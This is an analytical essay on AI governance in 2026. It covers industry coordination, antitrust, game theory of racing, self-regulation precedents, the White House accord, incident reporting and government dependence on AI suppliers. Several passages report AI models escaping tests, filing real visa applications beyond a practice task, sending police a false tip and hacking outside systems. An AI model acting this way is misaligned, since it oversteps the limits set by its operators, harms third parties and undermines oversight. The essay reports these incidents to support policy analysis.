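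An exemption from antitrust law would remove this risk, but critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". Suppose four companies each spend $5 billion a year on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other three. If they all agree to skip a year, each saves $5 billion and keeps most of its customers, who go on paying for older models. The agreement might also prevent a disaster, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether the companies made it for safety or for profit.

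In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a much narrower bill. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would exempt AI companies that share information about threats. A company whose agents had escaped from a test could tell its competitors how the agents got out. Sharing this information wouldn't restrict anyone's output, so the cartel charge is much weaker against this bill than against an exemption for a joint slowdown.

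Sacks has a simpler answer, which is that a company that wants to slow down doesn't need permission. Bolt (2026) endorses it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks is right about a company acting alone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. But the companies want to move together because of that competitive disadvantage. In the example, a company that skips a year by itself saves the same $5 billion but may lose its customers to the other three.

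Companies could still cooperate in ways that carry less legal risk. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) looks for ways to permit safety cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. Congress could also order the slowdown. The companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other, and officials would decide how long the pause lasted.

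### Testing the speed limit

Outsiders can't be sure of Amodei's motives, but they can ask whom a proposal would burden, who would set its threshold, whether the company would accept it if no other company did, and whether independent people also want it. His proposed speed limit is specific enough for them to ask these questions about it.

It would mainly burden companies that use their own frontier models for research, including Anthropic, which counts in its favour. But a delay that applies equally to everyone also protects whoever is ahead. Suppose Anthropic leads a competitor by four months and each new model takes six months to develop. With a 90-day wait, each model takes about nine months, and the competitor is still four months behind. A leader might prefer that to a faster race it could lose.

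Congress would choose the length of the wait, but the more important choice is which models have to wait. Under the threshold in Anthropic's October draft, a start-up that had spent $14 million on computing might have to wait as long as Anthropic. A threshold of 10²⁷ operations would exempt the start-up.

Anthropic has accepted only part of the rule for itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it now waits 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what it wants the law to require. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps have some value, but perhaps not much. EconoTimes reports that the investment firm Wedbush expected no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. Karpf, summarizing his argument in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), remarked that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's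 shares to the public. Still, it isn't hypocritical to want a rule for everyone that would be ruinous to follow alone, so partial acceptance is weak evidence either way.

Many people who don't share Anthropic's interests want slower development. *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours rules on how companies use their computing power, partly because a malicious or incompetent government could more easily abuse rules based on subjective risk assessments. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers similarly called for restraint, though many of them presumably own shares in their employers. The plan and the staff's call support slowing down more than they support the exact waiting period that Amodei chose.

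The speed limit does reasonably well, mainly because Anthropic would have to obey it too. It would do worse if Congress copied the threshold from the October draft, because small developers would share the burden while Anthropic kept its lead.

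## Whether AI companies can regulate themselves

Congress has not acted on Amodei's proposal, so American AI developers still decide for themselves how careful to be, except where a few state laws such as SB 53 apply. They have reasons to be careful. Customers might leave a company whose model caused a disaster, and victims could sue it. Some leaders of the top developers were worried about AI long before they made money from it. A company that behaves well may also persuade legislators not to regulate it.

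Lawsuits deter a company less as the possible damage grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The owners of a company worth that much would lose at most $1.4 billion on average, so they have a financial reason to worry about only 14% of the expected harm.

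Fear of regulation can make companies restrain themselves, but only while the threat is credible. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which gave companies more reason to expect new laws. Concern for reputation works only if outsiders can find out what a company did, and they see little of what happens inside an AI lab. Conviction can work without outside scrutiny, but someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that her competitors are reckless may conclude that she has to beat them.

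### Why competition undoes restraint

Suppose two companies are each developing a new model, and each can be careful or race. The numbers in the table represent everything the companies care about, including profit and safety.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could promise each other to be careful, but the promise wouldn't change the payoffs, so each would still do better by racing.

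A large enough penalty for racing would make care the best choice for each company, whatever the other does. Suppose the penalty is 2. A company that races alone then gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both race, each gets 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it would get by being careful. Both companies therefore choose care, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if racers are always caught. If an auditor catches only 40% of them, a penalty of 2 costs a racer 0.8 on average, and racing is again the better choice.

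Companies that face each other repeatedly can sometimes stay careful without a penalty, because each can punish the other's cheating by racing in the next round. Suppose that after each round there is a 50% chance of another, and that both companies will race forever once either has cheated. Staying careful is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 on average, while cheating is worth 5, with 4 from the first round and 1 from all later rounds. If the chance of another round is only 20%, staying careful is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25. Staying careful is the better choice only when the chance of another round is above one in three. A company that expects its next model to give it an unbeatable lead has little reason to fear punishment in later rounds.

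Self-regulation also works only if the companies can see each other cheat, but other information about each other may make them less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams that could each go faster by skimping on safety. In their model, the danger increased with the number of teams. It also increased when the teams had better information about how capable each team was, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a good reason to cut corners.

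Nobody knows the real payoffs, and the answer depends on them. If a company that raced alone risked destroying itself along with everyone else, its payoff might be 2 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to be careful if it was confident the other would be too, so trustworthy inspections might be enough without any fine. People who expect AI companies to cooperate voluntarily are in effect assuming that the companies see the risks this way.

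### Chemicals, reactors and aircraft

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and pollution codes that its members had to adopt. In the 1990s the companies assessed their own compliance, and those that fell short had little to fear from the association.

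Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They tracked the toxic releases that companies had to report to the government from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for the toxicity of the chemicals and the size of the facility. They found no evidence that members improved faster because of the programme, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than other companies.

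Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion paper, they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Self-interest could explain the difference, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady pollution mostly hurts the neighbours.

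The nuclear industry did better at regulating itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams of engineers, some of them from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's account of how this worked, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another bad accident at any plant could close them all.

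INPO's president shared the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose business he was endangering. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance premiums. When these pressures failed, INPO had the backing of a government regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was failing, and the company's top executives soon left.

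Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably deserves only part of the credit, since the commission tightened its rules over the same years and there is no group of American reactors without INPO to compare with. Both INPO and the commission also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

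Boeing's case is a warning about co-regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Boeing employees to certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to them, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing was in a hurry because its competitor Airbus was already selling a more efficient plane. It had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

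New software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay Boeing had classed as potentially catastrophic. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by hiding the problem. This shows that a company can badly misjudge its own interests, even when carelessness is extremely expensive.

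| | Who checked | What a careless company faced | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Very little | Strong in many products |
| INPO | Engineers from outside the company | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, a regulator able to close the plant | Weak, as most utilities were local monopolies |
| Boeing and the 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Delay and lost sales if they reported a problem | Strong, from Airbus |

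Weak competition may matter most for self-regulation, and it is the hardest condition to copy. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to another utility, so it had less to gain from neglecting safety when others didn't. One AI developer's failure can hurt the others to some extent, as when OpenAI's escaped agents damaged trust in the whole industry. But AI developers also compete fiercely, and no American agency can close one of them as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

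### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026, using the president's preferred term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The heads of companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed that such companies should have four layers of control:

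1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

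The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Two of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

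Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft, Huang rallied support for it, and the two men and administration officials shaped the text, Stan writes, citing reports by Semafor and Politico. The companies therefore wrote much of what they signed. The four layers could still be a good design, since they resemble the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee.

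Financial auditors, though, work under laws that the companies didn't write. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred them from selling those companies certain other services. The accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its assessment. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the accord still leaves these questions open.

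The accord also lacks penalties, and it had no deadlines when the companies signed it. None of the four layers involves telling the public what the auditor found. Even the board committee may be weaker than it sounds. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In the race game, moral force matters to the extent that a company loses something by breaking a promise, perhaps its staff's loyalty or the president's favour. Nobody knows whether that loss exceeds 1.

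### When reporting became "not optional"

On the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case came soon after, on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to practise on a copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. Another model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

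The task force's leaders responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that they didn't explain how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be. Their statement cited the government's general duty to protect the country and the accord, a voluntary agreement that has no rule on reporting incidents.

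The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, got the job of designing a reporting system. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents.

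That guidance is more useful than its legal status suggests. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Hoefer notes that the guidance also covers near-misses and asks companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If several companies use the same definitions, officials can start to see which safeguards fail repeatedly.

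Companies have a reason to underreport incidents, because people who sue them can use an honest report as evidence. The task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but deliberate violations and accidents don't qualify. A rule for AI would need similar limits, or companies could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

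In early December the six companies accepted their first deadlines, with SpaceX replacing its subsidiary xAI. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. But outsiders can check by New Year whether a company has hired an auditor, which they couldn't do with the original text.

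The AI industry might get its own version of INPO. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. An AI organisation with those powers would change the payoffs in the race game, while one that only published good practices would be more like Responsible Care.

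### How the companies have kept their promises

From 2023, AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House, on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting their models' parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so these scores probably understate what some of them do, but the public has little reason to trust promises that nobody can check.

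In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received that share. OpenAI had already disbanded the team when the report came out.

Anthropic's best-known promise, in the policy it adopted in 2023, was to pause training more capable models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the reasoning of the race game, in which a company that stays careful alone gets 0. The reasoning may be correct, and Anthropic changed the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it. But people who had relied on the promise learned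 that Anthropic would keep it only until doing so put the company at a serious disadvantage.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signers within a week. Some may have had other reasons to criticise Anthropic, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that many informed people distrust Anthropic, but it contains no new facts about how the company's models behave.

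In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the evidence for Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

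METR's review is embarrassing for Anthropic, which gave METR the material for it. By O'Neill's standard, Anthropic made itself vulnerable. The review doesn't show that Anthropic is worse than other companies, which may not have shown an outsider as much. It also suggests that readers can learn little from a risk report that only the company has checked. METR wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

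OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation that Basu summarises. If this is right, the accord's first two layers would not have been enough there, because staff had already noticed the danger and told the people in charge. An external auditor or a board committee could have helped only if it had heard the same warnings and could insist on an answer.

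OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all voluntarily disclosed cases in which their models got out of tests. In July, Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune reported that the police had treated it as spam, so they might never have learned where it came from if Anthropic hadn't told them. But Anthropic didn't notice the tip until late September, and companies can't disclose what their own monitoring has missed.

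Companies have also held back products and research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's six-week delay followed in the autumn, and Anthropic has kept its limits on military use of its models despite heavy government pressure. The companies made real sacrifices each time. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company, and neither company is known to have lost its place among the leaders through a delay, so it is still unclear what they would do if that happened.

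### Whether a company's owners can hold it to its word

If a chief executive wants to release a model that the safety team considers dangerous, somebody inside the company needs the power to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to create a body with that power. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, and they need to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed.

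Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board, so investors can't simply vote in directors who promise higher profits. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. The trust didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with that change. There is no publicly known case of the trustees overruling the managers, so their independence remains untested.

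OpenAI's structure failed when it was tested in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied the computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board never explained itself well, so this wasn't a clear contest between safety and profit. But it showed that a board with full legal control of an AI company can still be forced to reverse a decision, because the staff can leave and the main supplier can hire them.

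When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors must disregard the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI accepted these terms in talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. This gives public officials some ability to enforce them, whereas Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer.

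But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee, and the Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. A 26% stake would be worth $364 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If halting a model cut that valuation by 5%, the Foundation would have about $18 billion less to spend on charity, which its directors could honestly see as a loss to the public.

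A stock market listing brings in investors who never agreed to restraint and can sell their shares any day if they object to it. But a listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can also face lawsuits and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the accord doesn't provide for. Perhaps for that reason, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Altman has said that OpenAI will delay its own listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

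Some companies have offered to share their wealth rather than their control. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and that Altman has floated giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. If OpenAI were valued at $1.4 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $70 billion. A safety rule that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would then cost the government $7 billion, which would give officials a new reason not to write it.

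## How reliance on AI suppliers makes governments weaker regulators

A rule that hurt OpenAI would cost the US government money even if the government owned no shares in the company. It taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it already has a larger claim on any future profits than a 5% stake would give it. Its agencies also use OpenAI's models, and its leaders answer to voters for an economy that relies on AI spending. Political scientists use the term structural power for the influence companies have, even without lobbying, because governments need what they provide.

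### Influence without lobbying

Governments need jobs and growth, but in a market economy they can't order companies to invest. Charles Lindblom based his argument in *The Market as Prison* (1982) on this. If a new law makes a planned factory unprofitable, the company cancels the factory, even if it doesn't want to punish anyone. Voters blame the government for the missing jobs, and officials remember this when someone proposes a similar law. They may drop the proposal before any company complains.

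Companies can always threaten to invest less, so that threat alone cannot explain why their political power varies. In the early 1970s, Congress passed tough laws on air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products that many companies opposed. David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that the power of American business rises and falls, so a good theory has to explain when it does.

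*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Pepper Culpepper, 2011) argues that businesses have less influence over rules when the public is paying attention. Culpepper compared political fights over hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, because the subject was technical and few voters followed it. They had more trouble over executive pay, which voters did follow. If he is right, AI companies should have more influence in a committee on testing standards than in a hearing about an AI agent that sent the police a false tip.

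Structural power also depends on where else a company can do business, as Culpepper and Raphael Reinke showed in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (2014). During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government pressed its largest banks to accept public money, including some that didn't want it. The reluctant banks gave in because their future income depended on the American market. HSBC, which earned most of its revenue outside Britain, was able to refuse to join the British government's scheme.

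Some companies can also count on their customers to oppose regulation. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber gain "platform power" because millions of people want their services to continue. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under his plan. The city backed down. It passed a limit in 2018, after several taxi drivers in financial trouble killed themselves. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's argument that platform power fades when people think about a company as citizens and not just as customers.

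AI companies have loyal customers too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for subscribers within days. A regulator who had ordered the withdrawal would have faced the same anger. But the polls and ballot measures of 2026 suggest that many Americans already worry about AI as citizens, so customer loyalty may protect these companies less than it protected Uber in 2015.

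### When a government will enforce a rule

Suppose a government is deciding whether to enforce a safety rule against a company that also supplies it. Let *B* be the benefit of enforcing the rule and *C* the ordinary cost, such as inspectors and lawyers. Let *q* be the chance that the supplier responds by withdrawing or degrading its service, and *D* the damage if it does. The government acts when:

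*B* > *C* + *qD*

With *B* = 100 and *C* = 20, the decision depends on the supplier:

| Chance of withdrawal (*q*) | Damage (*D*) | Expected cost (*C* + *qD*) | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 20 + 40 = 60 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 400 | 20 + 100 = 120 | No |
| 0.25 | 200, with a backup supplier | 20 + 50 = 70 | Yes |

The government stops enforcing the rule once *q* exceeds (100 − 20) / 400 = 0.2. A backup supplier that halves the damage raises this limit to 0.4, so it can make the government more willing to enforce the rule even if nobody uses the backup.

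Officials don't know *q* and have to guess. A supplier can easily raise their guess, perhaps by mentioning at a meeting that it is "reviewing its commitments". It may not have to say anything, since officials can become worried without prompting. This makes structural power difficult to observe. If a government never enforces a rule, its supplier never has to threaten it, and the records show a good relationship between them.

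A government can also choose a weaker rule, which might have a benefit of 60 and only a 5% chance of provoking the supplier to withdraw. The expected cost is 20 + 0.05 × 400 = 40, so the government gains 20. Under the strict rule, with a 25% chance of withdrawal, it would lose 20. The government therefore chooses the weaker rule, which leads outsiders to suspect that the supplier has captured it.

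The minister deciding may weigh the consequences differently from the public. She could lose her job if benefit payments stop because a supplier has left, but people harmed by an unsafe model may never learn which official allowed it. She will therefore tend to give *D* too much weight and *B* too little.

### What leaving costs the supplier

The model's biggest omission is the money a supplier loses by leaving. If a rule costs the supplier 50 and leaving the country costs it 150, leaving over that rule alone makes no sense. A government that knows both figures can treat *q* as close to zero. But a supplier that sells to many governments might leave one as a warning to the rest. If its departure deterred three other countries from adopting the same rule, it would avoid costs of 4 × 50 = 200, more than the 150 it would lose by leaving.

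In June 2025, Elon Musk made an unusually open threat to withdraw a service the US government depended on. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) recounts that Trump had threatened to withdraw billions of dollars of public money from Musk's companies during an argument over a budget bill. Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but he took it back within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. Each man would have harmed his own interests by carrying out his threat, which may be why neither did.

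A supplier can also stop providing a service because it has failed. The law professor Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, calls the large cloud companies "too big and too embedded to fail". No plausible fine would bankrupt Amazon, but an AI developer that loses money and depends on investors' confidence is more fragile, and officials who rely on its models have a reason to protect it. Teachout also writes that the big companies know they can use this power "to dictate policy", though her column gives no example of their doing so.

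### The US government as a customer

Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Low prices have since encouraged them to use more. OpenAI sold ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency until the end of September 2026. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that agencies now pay for what they use, at half the normal price. OpenAI has also waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month. For a million users, that waiver is worth $180 million a year at the list price, and OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT.

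The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates these deals, says its AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools and saved $1.4 billion. The real savings are smaller if agencies would have bought much less at full price. The new deal has no minimum order, so an agency can leave without paying a penalty. But it would still have to rewrite any programs and procedures it had built around the model, and it may have built many by the time the discount ends in December 2028.

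*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes how the Biden administration asked technology companies for help after cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s and got some "free" upgrades, including from Microsoft. ProPublica reported in 2024 that agencies that accepted Microsoft's free security products found it hard to switch when the trial ended, and paid for more expensive subscriptions. Dudley also warns that cloud companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who check their security claims for the government.

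Contract values are a poor measure of which government offices depend on AI, because an office that pays almost nothing for ChatGPT can still be unable to work without it. The Defense Department holds 1,319 of the 1,743 federal AI contracts and 98.9% of their potential value, or $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. All other agencies together hold contracts worth about $1 billion at most.

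The money matters much less to the suppliers. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a study from a British think tank, puts Microsoft's active Pentagon contracts in the 2025 fiscal year at just over $1.5 billion and its 2024 revenue at $281.7 billion. Even if all of that contract money arrived in a single year, it would be about 0.5% of revenue. The Pentagon would struggle to replace Microsoft, whose revenue would barely fall if it lost the contracts. The large cloud companies probably value these contracts more for the influence and prestige they bring.

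Governments can still make demands of AI suppliers because they are large customers. The GSA has proposed contract terms that include "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns*, reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected to the revised terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far such demands can go.

Suppliers also give the government AI tools and sponsorship. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a federal research programme. Google and SpaceX sponsored the September launch of America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about public services, and they also supply its AI. *Everything to know about America.gov,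 Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the government's chief design officer as saying that the site runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, the model made by SpaceX's xAI.

Having two suppliers limits the damage if one leaves. For now the site mostly gives information available elsewhere, so an outage would be only a nuisance. The government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. If agencies then close their older websites and telephone lines, *D* will rise sharply.

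### Promoter, rival of China and possible shareholder

The US government also plans to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*). In September it began trying to persuade other G20 countries to take a "hands-off" approach to regulating AI (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Administration Tells G20 Governments to Back Off From Regulating AI*). An official who finds a serious flaw in one of these companies' models would embarrass colleagues who are recommending it to foreign ministers.

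Competition with China strengthens this conflict of interest. The White House's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the enforcement model, the race adds to *C*, because any delay to an American AI model counts as a gain for China. A six-month delay to a frontier model might help Chinese developers, and a rule on how chatbots talk to children would help them much less, but a company can use the same argument against both. The race can also favour regulation, since a government that fears China has good reason to make developers protect their models from theft.

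Sam Altman's idea of a public stake in OpenAI would also give citizens a direct financial interest in the company. The stake would work something like Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. VandeHei and Allen write that the plan is preliminary and would probably need Congress's approval. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $200 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, everyone would get $8, which is too little to turn voters against a safety rule. Alaskans have received about $1,000 or more in recent years, and cutting their dividend is politically risky. If AI companies grew as much as their owners hope and several joined the fund, the companies could gain a form of platform power even over people who never use AI.

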